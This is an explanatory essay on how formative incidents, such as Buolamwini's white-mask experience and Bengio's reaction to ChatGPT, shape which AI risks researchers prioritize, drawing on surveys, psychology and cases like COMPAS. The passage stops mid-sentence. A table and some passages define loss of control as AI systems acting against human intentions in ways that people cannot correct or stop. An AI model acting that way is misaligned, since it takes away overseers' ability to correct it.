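# How formative incidents shape which AI risks researchers prioritize

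## What is a formative incident, and which AI risks do researchers disagree about?

Many people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) think it is dangerous, but they disagree about which danger should come first, and a fair number trace their concern to a particular event. Joy Buolamwini recalls in *Artificial intelligence has a problem with gender and racial bias* that in 2015, as a graduate student at MIT, she discovered that some facial analysis software could not detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. Yoshua Bengio, who had been doing AI research since 1986, grew increasingly worried in the months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. He writes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he concluded nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable.

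Buolamwini worries about people whom the technology already fails, while Bengio worries mostly about systems more capable than any that existed when he wrote. A person can hold both worries, but researchers who lean one way have argued for years, sometimes bitterly, with those who lean the other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) describe the dispute as a struggle over how to divide scarce resources, including funding and public attention, between competing concerns. One possible explanation for the disagreement is that people keep giving priority to the risk that first alarmed them.

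### Incidents, stories and priorities

A formative incident is a datable event that a researcher or community credits with creating or redirecting its concern about AI. This definition relies on their own account and doesn't require proof that the event caused the concern. Bengio, for example, had spent years on guardrails against discrimination before ChatGPT turned his attention to catastrophe. The date may be only approximate, because a change in concern can take time. ChatGPT has a release date, but Bengio began by looking for its failures and took a month or two to be impressed.

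An origin story is the account a researcher later gives of how a concern began. The researcher can tell the story of a single incident many times and start it in different places. *When the Robot Doesn't See Dark Skin*, for example, starts before Buolamwini's experience with the mask, with a college project in which a robot could not detect her face and she used her white roommate's face to finish the assignment.

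A person's risk priority is the risk they put first when attention, money or working time is limited. People can believe in a risk without giving it priority. Bengio, for example, read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that advanced AI could escape human control. He followed the argument and thought it deserved attention, but carried on with his research much as before.

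Two people can even agree on every forecast and still rank the risks differently. Suppose that both put the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next twenty years at 5 percent, and both are certain that biased software will cost a great many people jobs and loans over the same period. One of them multiplies the probability by the number of people affected, gets an enormous figure for the catastrophe, and works on that. The other thinks that harm to people who are already badly off should count for more. She also knows how to get a biased hiring tool withdrawn this year, and has no idea how to bring the 5 percent down. (The numbers are invented, but the difference in values is not: Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, find mainly utilitarian values on one side of the quarrel, and on the other a special regard for those who carry the heaviest burdens.)

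A similar pattern appears when experts rate many risks at once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks in late 2025, over three rounds in which they could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. On average, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe (for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses) within five years if organizations and governments took no new precautions. But when each expert had to pick three top concerns, their choices varied widely, and the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 percent of the lists. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth by severity.

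Part of that mismatch arises because the two rankings come from partly different people. Experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, whereas everyone chose top concerns from the full list. Saeri and colleagues also allow that experts may care about things the severity scale did not capture, which would be a difference of priority in the sense used here.

Real disputes tend to mix beliefs about which dangers are real with priorities among them. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to warn about AI, said on CNN that Timnit Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Google had fired Gebru in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on AI's harms to marginalized people. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee who now runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, answered Hinton in Fast Company's *Researcher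 Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. Whittaker said that discrimination is existential for the people who suffer it, and that the corporations that control AI are the more pressing problem. Whittaker also doubted that Hinton's danger was real, saying that there was no evidence of consciousness in large models and that people could still unplug the servers. The second point is stronger, because the worry about control does not depend on consciousness. Bristow and colleagues describe the probability that people assign to uncontrollable AI as arguably one of the root differences between the camps, and trace later arguments about urgency and money back to it.

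### The main concerns

Four families of concern account for most of the argument. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, give a rough idea of their size. In June and July 2024 they asked AI researchers around the world "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories. The nearest categories are these:

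| Concern | What it covers | Share of answers, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Present harms | Damage that deployed AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance or wrongful arrest | Bias 4.5%; privacy 4.0% |
| Misuse | Harm done by people who use AI for bad ends, such as propaganda or attacks | Malicious use 10.6% |
| Loss of control | AI systems act against human intentions, and people cannot correct or stop them | Alignment and control 4.0%; existential risk 3.4% |
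| Concentration of power | A few companies or governments control AI and gain wealth and influence that others cannot check | Power concentration 3.9% |

The shares can overlap because one answer could fall into up to three categories, but all of them are small. Many researchers named something outside the four families, including jobs (7.1 percent) and hype (5.1 percent), and 1.4 percent said that nothing worried them. These answers are more than two years old, which is a long time in this field, and they come from a small minority of the roughly 99,500 people whom O'Donovan and colleagues invited. The panel that Saeri and colleagues consulted a year later was more concerned about large-scale dangers, and power centralization ranked second among its top concerns at 23.5 percent. But that panel was smaller and more specialized, and its members chose three risks from a list, so the two sets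 of percentages do not measure a change over time.

These families of risk overlap. A government that uses face recognition to track its critics is misusing AI and causing present harm, and is probably concentrating power as well. The categories used by Saeri and colleagues also overlap. They put a harm under "weapons and cyberattacks" if it requires a human to wield the AI, and under "dangerous capabilities" if it could result from misuse, misaligned goals or accident. They concede that an AI which helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both.

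Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe disempowerment of humanity. People usually use the phrase with loss of control in mind, but an engineered pandemic or a dictatorship that no one could overthrow could also qualify, so existential risk is not a fifth family. Researchers also disagree about the word "existential". As Whittaker's answer to Hinton shows, some use it for threats to the survival of a particular community.

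### Two communities, and everyone else

The AI ethics community mainly studies present harms and the institutions behind them, while the AI safety community mainly studies loss of control and catastrophic misuse. Both took formal shape from the mid-2010s, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). AI ethics grew out of older work on the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum once deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm. AI safety has its intellectual roots in arguments by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky about machines that did not yet exist. If that history is right, visible incidents contributed more to the growth of AI ethics than to the beginnings of AI safety.

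AI safety and AI ethics researchers can diagnose the same failure differently. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers often suspect the designers gave the system the wrong objective, while ethics researchers suspect the system has learned and amplified an existing injustice. Because of their diagnosis, safety researchers look for better objectives, or for ways to inspect and restrain the system. Ethics researchers ask who chose the objective, and they turn to regulation and to participation by the people affected.

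The split became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other AI risk researchers objected that the letter focused on speculative dangers while the industry was already doing harm.

Most research papers are less heated. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 of them, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety, and used a language model to score how far each paper engages with the other field. They checked by hand every paper the model flagged and a sample of the rest. They class 95.4 percent as disengaged, and only 32 papers, under 1 percent, set out to discredit the other side. Three quarters of the ethics papers never mention AI safety, and 60 percent of the safety papers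 never mention AI ethics. This is arguably a more serious division than a quarrel, because both fields study how to explain what AI systems do, how to test them properly, and how to make up for weak governance. But a paper about a technical bug has no particular reason to discuss anybody's priorities, and people quarrel about them mostly in interviews and on social media, which a collection of papers leaves out.

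Many researchers belong to neither community, as the scattered answers that O'Donovan and colleagues received suggest. Bristow and colleagues list other groups with their own views of AI risk, such as security professionals, regulators and open-source developers. The two communities also overlap. Roytburg and Miller classified authors at twelve conferences by the keywords in their papers, and 51 percent of those with at least two relevant papers came out as mixed. The bar for "mixed" was low, since a single keyword from the other field was enough, but this shared vocabulary still complicates any explanation of why "the ethics people" and "the safety people" disagree.

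### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A formative incident raises three questions: did it cause the concern, does it explain why the disagreement lasts, and does it bear on who is right? A good answer to one settles very little about the others.

To show that an incident caused a researcher's concern, we would need to know what the researcher would have done without it. Bengio already knew Russell's argument in 2019, and might have changed his mind a year or two later for some other reason. People who are already moving towards a view can easily attribute the change to one vivid event, because that makes it easier to explain.

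Even if the incident did cause the concern, it would not explain why the dispute has gone on for years, since each side has by now heard about the other's incidents. Researchers who study discrimination have used ChatGPT, and researchers who study loss of control know that face recognition has failed on dark skin. Something else must keep their priorities different. It could be their values, their expectations about the technology, or the people they work with. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship links joined authors in the same class. The incident may only have influenced which community a person joined.

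The way a belief began does not make it false. Someone who took up seismology after living through an earthquake is not wrong about earthquakes for that reason. An incident can also be evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For example, software might miss a dark-skinned face and then detect a white mask. If that result is twenty times more probable when the software handles dark skin badly than when it handles all skin equally well, it is strong evidence that the software is biased. The same result has a ratio of about one on whether anyone could control a superhuman AI, so it is no evidence either way. An incident can therefore fully justify a belief about one risk without showing how that risk compares with others.

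### What the evidence consists of

First-person accounts like Bengio's and Buolamwini's, and interviews like Whittaker's, are the richest sources. Surveys cover many more people and usually record their current views, although a few directly examine the causes of disagreement. One of these is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), where "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. It found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Reading about the risk may make people worry, or people who aren't worried may not bother to read about it. Studies of communities, such as the two analyses of papers, record who works with whom and on what, but not why any of them started.

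Sampling is a weakness throughout this research. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, but they recruited mainly through a conference that exists to bring AI safety and AI ethics together, so their sample probably left out the people in each camp who are most hostile to the other.

The main limit, however, is that researchers produced most of this evidence when they already knew what they had come to believe, and memory is unreliable in such conditions. *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher's look back over twelve years of arguing about AI risk, corrects its previous instalment, which had implied that Russell began to speak out after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, but Russell had raised the subject on a conference panel in 2013. Bengio wrote within a year of ChatGPT's release, sooner than is usual for such accounts, and still warned that cognitive biases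 were probably affecting his thinking. The surveys do not solve this problem, because neither O'Donovan and colleagues nor Saeri and colleagues questioned the same people before and after an incident. Records from the time are better evidence where they exist. Bengio's signature on the March 2023 letter has a date, for instance, but the main evidence of what he thought in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release is his later recollection.

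## How can one event change which risks a person puts first?

Bengio's change of mind after ChatGPT seems to have been mostly a matter of learning from evidence, but events can also influence people in ways that have less to do with evidence. A vivid incident can make someone overestimate how often such things happen. It can make them angry enough to act on something they already partly knew, or happen early enough in their life to affect how they interpret later events. Sometimes an incident matters mainly because it led to someone getting a job.

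### Learning from evidence

Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how far evidence should move a belief. A person multiplies the odds they gave a hypothesis beforehand by the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that in late 2022 two researchers, Ana and Tom, both give human-level AI within 20 years a 5 percent chance, which is odds of 1 to 19. Each then spends an evening reading the output of a fluent new chatbot. Ana thinks that such a chatbot had a 50 percent chance of existing by now if human-level AI is less than 20 years away, and only a 5 percent chance if it is further off. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 10. Her odds go to 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 34 percent. Tom thinks that fluency comes from copying patterns in an enormous amount of text, and that engineers would have managed it by now whether or not human-level AI was close. He puts the two chances at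 60 and 50 percent, so his ratio is 1.2, his odds go to 1.2 to 19, and he ends up at about 6 percent. (All of these numbers are invented.)

They disagree about what the chatbot's fluency indicates, although both read the same chatbot's output and did the arithmetic correctly. They probably disagreed about this before 2022 too, but it didn't affect their forecasts until there was a fluent chatbot to interpret.

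More evidence will not necessarily lead them to agree soon. If a later system impresses them equally, with a likelihood ratio of 5 for both, Ana goes to 72 percent and Tom to 24 percent. Her odds are still about eight times his, as they were after the chatbot, because evidence they read the same way multiplies both sets of odds by the same number. Two people can therefore both reason well and still disagree for years.

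Whether a new forecast changes a person's priorities depends on how much it changes their estimate of the risk and how large a risk they would act on. Suppose Ana and Tom also agree that human-level AI, if it comes, has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The chatbot then raises Ana's estimate of the risk of that catastrophe from 0.5 percent to 3.4 percent, and Tom's from 0.5 percent to 0.6 percent. If each of them would change fields for a risk above 2 percent, Ana changes fields and Tom does not.

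Researchers should also lower their estimates when an event that would have raised them doesn't happen. On Ana's numbers, if no fluent chatbot had appeared by late 2022, she should have lowered her 5 percent to about 2.7 percent. Capability jumps, meaning new AI systems that do markedly more than informed observers expected, get far more attention than years in which an expected system fails to arrive. A researcher whose concern rises with every impressive release and never falls in between is not following Bayes' rule, even if each increase looks reasonable on its own.

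People don't always follow Bayes' rule. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people read short personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group with 70 percent engineers, and others that the group had 30 percent. By Bayes' rule, the odds on "engineer" should have been 5.44 times as high in the first case as in the second. The two sets of answers were essentially the same, because people went by the sketch and ignored the starting odds. If Ana did that with the chatbot, treating near and distant human-level AI as equally likely to begin with, she would arrive at 91 percent instead of 34.

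### Availability

People often judge how common or likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this shortcut the availability heuristic. It usually works because common things are easier to remember, but famous and dramatic things are too.

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) reports ten studies of the shortcut. In one, people heard a recorded list of 39 names. Some lists had 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and on others the sexes were reversed. Of 99 listeners asked whether their list had more men or more women, 80 picked the sex with the famous names, which was always the smaller group. Other listeners were asked to write down the names, and they recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous ones and 8.4 of the 20 others. In another study, most people thought that letters such as K and R appear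 more often at the start of an English word than in third place, when the opposite is true. Paying them for accuracy made no difference.

These experiments concern names, letters and word pairs. For frightening events, Tversky and Kahneman rely on the reader's own experience that accidents seem more likely for a while after one sees an overturned car by the road, and that an accidental nuclear war seems more likely after one sees a film about it. These examples are plausible, but they are weaker evidence than the rest of the paper. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In one study, people were generally accurate when they judged how often pairs of personality traits had appeared together, with a slight bias towards pairs that seemed to belong together.

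Availability, or how easily a risk comes to mind, can rise even when a person learns almost nothing about the risk. A film about nuclear war makes the risk more available but contains almost no evidence about its likelihood, so a good Bayesian would leave the cinema with the same estimate. Availability could rise in the same way for an AI researcher who spends a week with the family of a wrongly arrested man, or who reads a well-written story about an AI takeover.

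Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge the likelihood of an unprecedented event by how easily they can construct a plausible scenario for it. They add that a compelling scenario can make it harder to think of others, particularly ones that end differently. Human extinction through AI has no precedent, so this reliance on availability could bias estimates of it in either direction. Someone with a detailed takeover scenario in mind may overestimate the risk, while someone who tries for a minute, thinks of nothing convincing and concludes that the danger is fanciful may underestimate it.

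Experience can also limit how severe a risk people worry about. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 monograph by the geographer Robert Kates on flood plain managers, who tended to treat the largest flood they had recently experienced as the largest they needed to worry about. By analogy, a researcher who has documented many cases of biased software may know well how bad such cases get but have a poor sense of anything worse. This analogy is not evidence that anything worse is coming.

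Availability alone should make priorities change often. Seeing an overturned car raises the perceived risk of an accident only temporarily, and a vivid incident of a different kind should shift the same person's attention to another risk. Since many AI researchers have kept the same priority for a decade, something must keep the memory fresh. It may be preoccupation, because people who keep thinking about an outcome can recall it easily, and AI researchers think about their chosen risk as part of their job.

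### Moral shock

A moral shock is an event or piece of information that outrages people enough to make them act, even if they know nobody already involved. Jasper and Poulsen (1995) proposed the idea in *Recruiting Strangers and Friends* because research on social movements had concentrated on how people join through friends and earlier activism. They surveyed animal rights and anti-nuclear protesters, and found that fewer of the animal rights protesters named family, friends or previous causes as reasons for taking part. These protesters had often joined in direct response to pictures and descriptions of suffering.

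Like most research on recruitment, the study covers only the people who turned up, so it cannot show how many others were sickened by the same pictures but did not join. The samples were also quite different. *Selection and response bias* (Walgrave and Verhulst, 2011) lists Jasper and Poulsen's survey as having 273 respondents from a 1984 protest at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, compared with 270 in New York and 30 in Berkeley in 1988. It gives no response rate for any of them. Some of the difference between the causes could come from the place, the year or who replied.

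The philosopher Katie Stockdale distinguishes shock from surprise. As Simon reports her view in *Shocking Others*, an event shocks us to the extent that we were not emotionally prepared for it, and whether we expected it doesn't matter much. A doctor who knows the survival rate for a cancer can still be shocked when a patient dies. Similarly, a researcher may know that a face recognition system has a high error rate for some group and still be shocked to watch it fail on a friend. The shock changes how much the errors matter to her, and so what she works on, even if her estimate of the error rate stays the same. Moral shock therefore best fits cases in which a person's priorities change but their beliefs about the risks don't.

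El Kurd observes in *Transnational Moral shocks* that people have often used the concept of moral shock to explain protests after the fact. If an outrage counts as a moral shock only when a protest follows, the theory can never be wrong. To test it, we would have to predict which incidents will shock which researchers, and then see who changed their work.

Whether a moral shock succeeds also seems to depend on the frameworks people already have, as Wrenn (2013) concludes from a literature review in *Resonance of Moral Shocks in Abolitionist Animal Rights Advocacy*. A picture of a caged animal may have little effect on someone who thinks that animals are there for human use. Similarly, a case of discrimination presumably shocks AI researchers who already see technology as a question of justice more easily than those who see it as engineering.

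A shock that draws people into a cause may not keep them there. Wrenn's *Shocked or Satiated?*, a later study of veteran activists, found that violent imagery traumatized them and did not motivate them. If the same is true of researchers, a moral shock could explain why someone started working on a subject, but not why they stayed with it for fifteen years.

### Lasting effects of experience

In a 1928 essay on generations, the sociologist Karl Mannheim argued that people's early impressions form their natural picture of the world, which they use to interpret later experiences. He also argued that young people who live through the same upheaval can split into hostile groups that draw opposite conclusions from it.

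Political scientists later turned part of this into a testable claim, that people change their attitudes readily in late adolescence and early adulthood (roughly 18 to 25) and much less afterwards. This is called the impressionable years hypothesis. Krosnick and Alwin (1989), in *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, compared it with a rival hypothesis that people grow more resistant to change every year. They used American election surveys from the 1950s, 1970s and 1980 that had questioned the same people more than once, and the impressionable years hypothesis fit the data better. *How are an individual's political values formed?* (2026) describes the support for it as reasonable, which seems about right.

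*Opening "Openness to Change"* found that young adults were more sensitive to the Watergate scandal than their elders. Looking at Watergate holds exposure constant, which addresses the objection that the young may change more because more happens to them as they leave home, start work and meet new people.

It is less clear how open people are to changing their minds at older ages. In *Social Power and Attitude Strength Over the Life Course*, Eaton, Visser and colleagues (2009) say that social scientists believed until recently that people become steadily less open with age. They link middle-aged people's resistance to change to the positions of power they tend to hold, which would mean that people become more open again later. This matters for AI because some of the best-known changes of mind came late. Bengio had been in the field for 36 years when ChatGPT appeared, so early impressions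 are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Economists have put numbers on a similar idea. Malmendier and Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, asked whether people who have lived through bad stock markets avoid stocks later, as folklore has it about the generation of the Great Depression. They took American household survey data from 1960 to 2007 and gave each person a score, the weighted average of all the yearly stock returns since that person's birth. The weight on the return from k years ago is

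weight(k) = (age − k)^λ ÷ [(age − 1)^λ + (age − 2)^λ + … + 1^λ]

The exponent λ, estimated from the data, sets how much weight each past year gets. Malmendier and Nagel found that λ is above zero, which means recent years count for more; at zero, every year of life would count equally. People who had lived through low returns said they were less willing to take financial risks. They were less likely to own stocks, put less of their money into them if they did, and were more pessimistic about future returns. These results hold after controlling for age, survey year and household characteristics.

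Setting λ = 1, for illustration only, keeps the formula simple. Last year's return then gets a weight of 2 divided by age, so a crash last year counts for 6.7 percent of a 30-year-old's total experience and 3.3 percent of a 60-year-old's. By the time the 30-year-old turns 60, the weight of that crash has dropped to 1.6 percent. Young people react more strongly to a crash because they have fewer other years to weigh it against.

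People often cite this theory alongside the impressionable years hypothesis, but the two make different predictions. If a researcher encountered a biased system as a student at 22 and a startling chatbot at 49, the impressionable years hypothesis predicts that the biased system should still have more influence at 50, while the economists' formula gives more weight to the chatbot.

Experience affects experts as well as ordinary investors who know little financial history, which matters here because AI researchers are experts. Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, studied votes from March 1951 to January 2014 by the Federal Reserve committee that sets American interest rates. They calculated the inflation forecast each member would make based on inflation during their own lifetime, then compared members at the same meeting, who all faced the same economy. When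 a member's forecast was one standard deviation higher than was typical at that meeting, the chance of a "hawkish" dissent, a vote for tighter policy, rose by about a third, and the chance of a dissent for looser policy fell by about a third.

In their published forecasts, the members also put a weight of at least 37 percent on personal experience. Malmendier and colleagues take this as a sign that experience changes what people believe will happen, since disliking inflation would not, by itself, obviously change a forecast. They also estimate that without the influence of personal experience, the committee would often have set interest rates half a percentage point to a full point lower in the 2000s.

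This is probably the best evidence that personal history can divide well-informed people who have access to the same data. It applies less well to formative incidents, however, because people experience inflation every month of their lives and agree on how to measure it. They encounter a face tracker only once or twice, and there is no agreed way to combine that experience with an encounter with a chatbot.

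If personal experience has a lasting effect on which risks AI researchers put first, those who lived through an incident should rank risks differently from those who only read about it, even when both groups know all the facts. This difference should shrink slowly as people have new experiences, and living through contrary events should shrink it more than reading contrary evidence.

### Career selection

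An incident can also change a person's priorities by changing their job. Suppose a graduate student writes a paper about a biased system she came across. The paper gets attention, which helps her get a grant to look for more cases and then a job with colleagues who do the same. Ten years later she has seen hundreds of biased systems and very few failures of control. A student who started with a misbehaving game-playing program could end up having seen many failures of control and few biased systems. By then, the original incident may no longer influence either of them directly, as evidence or as a memory.

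Small pieces of evidence add up quickly over a career. Tom's single chatbot, with its likelihood ratio of 1.2, barely changed his estimate, but ten independent observations of the same strength would multiply his odds by 6.2 and raise his estimate from 5 percent to about 25. This is sound if he allows for how the observations reached him, which is harder than it sounds. A tester whose job is to find biased software might look hard enough to find an example in 90 percent of months if bias is widespread, and in 75 percent of months if it is rare. Each monthly find then has a ratio of only 1.2. If she treats each one as something she stumbled on, and gives it a ratio of 3, ten finds in a row will multiply her odds by 59,049 instead of 6.2. People paid to make AI models misbehave have the same problem.

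A career can also keep a researcher working on one risk without changing her beliefs about which risk is greatest. After ten years, the bias researcher knows which tests work and which officials answer email. She would be a beginner again if she moved to another risk, so she could reasonably accept that loss of control is the larger danger and still think she does more good working on bias. Her specialty is enough to produce this effect, though funders and conferences may strengthen it.

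There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. AI researchers tend to write papers with their own camp, which fits it well, but people who already agree also tend to seek each other out. Jasper and Poulsen's anti-nuclear protesters offer an indirect parallel. They named friends, family and earlier activism more often than the animal rights protesters did, which suggests that people can come to a cause through those around them, without a shock. A proper test of how careers affect priorities would compare researchers' priorities before and after they entered a field more or less by accident, for example because a company reorganized its teams.

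### Telling the mechanisms apart

The mechanisms make different predictions about when a priority moves, how it stands up to contrary evidence, and who else should share it.

| Mechanism | When does the priority move? | Does it survive contrary evidence? | Do people without the experience share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from evidence | As soon as the person takes in the evidence | It weakens in proportion to the evidence | Yes, if they know the same facts and interpret them alike |
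| Availability | At once, then it fades | It resists statistics, but a vivid event of another kind can displace it | Only if something else made the danger vivid to them |
| Moral shock | Abruptly, and more in what people do than in what they forecast | Yes, if the evidence is only about probabilities | Sometimes, if they share the values and joined another way |
| Lasting experience | At the time, and more among the young | Mostly, wearing down over years | Less often, even when they know the same facts |
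| Career selection | Gradually, after the change of job | Usually, while the person stays in the job | Yes, if they do the same work |

Timing is the easiest of these to look up and the least informative, because every mechanism except career selection allows an immediate change. It is mainly useful for ruling out an incident as the origin of a concern. If a researcher was already publishing on a risk a year before the incident that supposedly revealed it, the incident did not start the concern. Checking this requires records from the time.

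Contrary evidence is a better test, but a priority can survive it even when the person has taken it into account. If Ana, at 34 percent, sees a disappointing new model, which is evidence with a likelihood ratio of one half, she should drop to about 21 percent. On the earlier assumptions, that still leaves the catastrophe at 2.1 percent, just above the level at which she would change fields. One therefore has to ask people for their estimates as well as their priorities. Someone who is learning should lower their estimate even if their priority stays the same. If they agree that the evidence was relevant but don't lower their estimate, something other than learning is keeping it high.

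The most useful comparison is probably with people who never had the experience. If researchers who only read about an incident changed their priorities as much as those who were there, that counts against lasting experience as the explanation and leaves learning as a good candidate. If the people who share the concern are those who do the same work, whatever first brought them to it, career selection looks stronger. Agreement alone can't distinguish learning from career selection, because people in the same job usually know the same facts. A study would have to follow them after they change jobs to see whether their priorities change too.

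Several mechanisms can act on one person in turn. A shock might lead a student to write her first paper, and in the job that follows she might find good evidence that persuades her. The tests would then give different results in her first year and her tenth. Comparing her with students who had the same shock but went on to do something else would help, but they are hard to find because people seldom write about how they came to a concern they later dropped.

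## How did encounters with biased systems shape the AI ethics community?

Several of the people who built the field of AI ethics have described witnessing software failures, usually ones that harmed people with dark skin. A single failure is weak evidence of bias, because every program makes mistakes. Most of these researchers went on to count the mistakes and examine who was harmed, and their results are among the field's best-known early findings.

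### Arrest ads and black names

Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard computer scientist, searched for her own name online and saw an advertisement headed "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sold access to public records and had no arrest record for her. The company's ads on searches for several women named Jill did not mention arrest, although it had arrest records under those names.

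For *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Sweeney collected 2,184 full names of real people. They shared 63 first names, nearly all from earlier studies of names given mostly to black or mostly to white babies in the US. She searched for each person on Google and on the Reuters news site, which carried Google's ads. On Reuters, where more of the ads appeared, about 60 percent of Instant Checkmate's ads for black-identifying names suggested an arrest, compared with 48 percent for white-identifying names. The figure was 86 percent for DeShawn and 23 percent for Jill, but some names were exceptions, such as Dustin, a mostly white name, at 81 percent. Sweeney's own first name, Latanya, had led her to the pattern, but its figure on Reuters was only 42 percent.

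Instant Checkmate replied that it had given Google the same ad text for groups of last names, regardless of first name. The bias could have arisen without either company intending it. Advertisers could submit several versions of an ad, and if Google's software favored the version that people clicked on most, it could have reproduced the public's prejudices. Sweeney did not determine the cause, but concluded that people who design technology may now have to think about structural racism.

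### COMPAS and the meaning of "fair"

The next landmark began with journalists rather than a personal encounter. American courts were using software to score how likely defendants were to reoffend, and Attorney General Eric Holder had asked a commission to study whether the scores were biased. The commission was not doing the study, so ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, did its own and published it in May 2016 as *Machine Bias*.

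ProPublica's reporters obtained scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe, for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had been arrested again within two years. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 people. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 48 percent of white defendants and 28 percent of black defendants as low risk.

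Northpointe replied that its scores meant about the same thing for both races. ProPublica's own figures support this. Of the people rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants were arrested again. An outside rejoinder, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, concluded that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown any racial bias in COMPAS.

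Both sets of percentages were right, and a tool like COMPAS could hardly have avoided the conflict between them. In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were arrested again. Suppose the rates are 50 and 40 percent in two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, a tool flags 70 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group, it correctly flags 350 people, so it must flag 583 in all. The other 233 are false alarms, or 47 percent of the 500 people who don't reoffend. In the second group, the same calculation gives 187 false alarms among 600 people, or 31 percent. The first two measures are the same for both groups, but the false alarm rates differ because the reoffending rates do.

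Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a general version for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration: of the people in each group who get a score of, say, 60 percent, 60 percent reoffend.
- Balance for the positive class: people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
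- Balance for the negative class: people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

The core of the proof is short. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, x the average score of those who do, and y the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the average score of the whole group equal to p, so

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, which rearranges to y ÷ (1 − x) = p ÷ (1 − p)

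The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. The left side is then the same for both, so p must also be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 1 and y is 0, which makes the division impossible. The result also applies to a human judge who estimates probabilities.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) found that a tool can keep its scores calibrated while issuing separate high-risk or low-risk recommendations with equal error rates across groups. The method worked on COMPAS, but it only partly solves the problem because, by the arithmetic above, a "high risk" recommendation would be right less often for the group that reoffends less.

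The data also measure reoffending only through arrests. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the gap between 51 and 39 percent reflects policing rather than reoffending. A score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests and still pass on that bias.

COMPAS gave researchers two problems to work on. One was the mathematics of fairness, which became a subject of its own. The other was who gets to choose between measures of fairness. A defendant who would not have reoffended cares most about false alarms, while a judge may care most about what a score means, and better software can't settle which measure to use.

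### The mask and *Gender Shades*

When Buolamwini put on the white mask in 2015, she was building the Aspire Mirror, an art project that would lay a lion's face, or Serena Williams's, over the viewer's reflection. In Masters of Scale's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*, she recalls that before the software detected the mask, it had detected a crude smiley face she drew on her palm.

In *Fighting the "coded gaze"*, a short talk for the Ford Foundation, Buolamwini identifies the mask incident as the moment she decided to investigate. In a longer 2019 essay, republished by Google Arts & Culture, she describes a slower change. She demonstrated the mirror with a lighter-skinned volunteer and moved on. She then reused the code in a project that let people paint a wall with their smiles, and darker-skinned people struggled with it. The mask continued to "haunt" her, she writes, but the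 problem did not seem urgent until she read a 2016 Georgetown Law report on police use of face recognition. According to the report, more than 117 million American adults were in networks that police could search with software nobody had audited for accuracy.

If the essay is right, Buolamwini learned of the flaw from the mask and of how much it could matter from the Georgetown report. She probably needed both, since many people read the report without changing careers, and she herself had not pursued the problem when the robot failed to detect her in college.

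She then ran the test that became her thesis. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, first looked at two standard collections of face photographs and found that 79.6 and 86.2 percent of the people in them had lighter skin. A program could score well on such a collection and still do badly on everyone else. So they assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, chosen for a good balance of men and women. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. In April and May 2017 they had three commercial systems guess whether each face was male or female, with these error rates:

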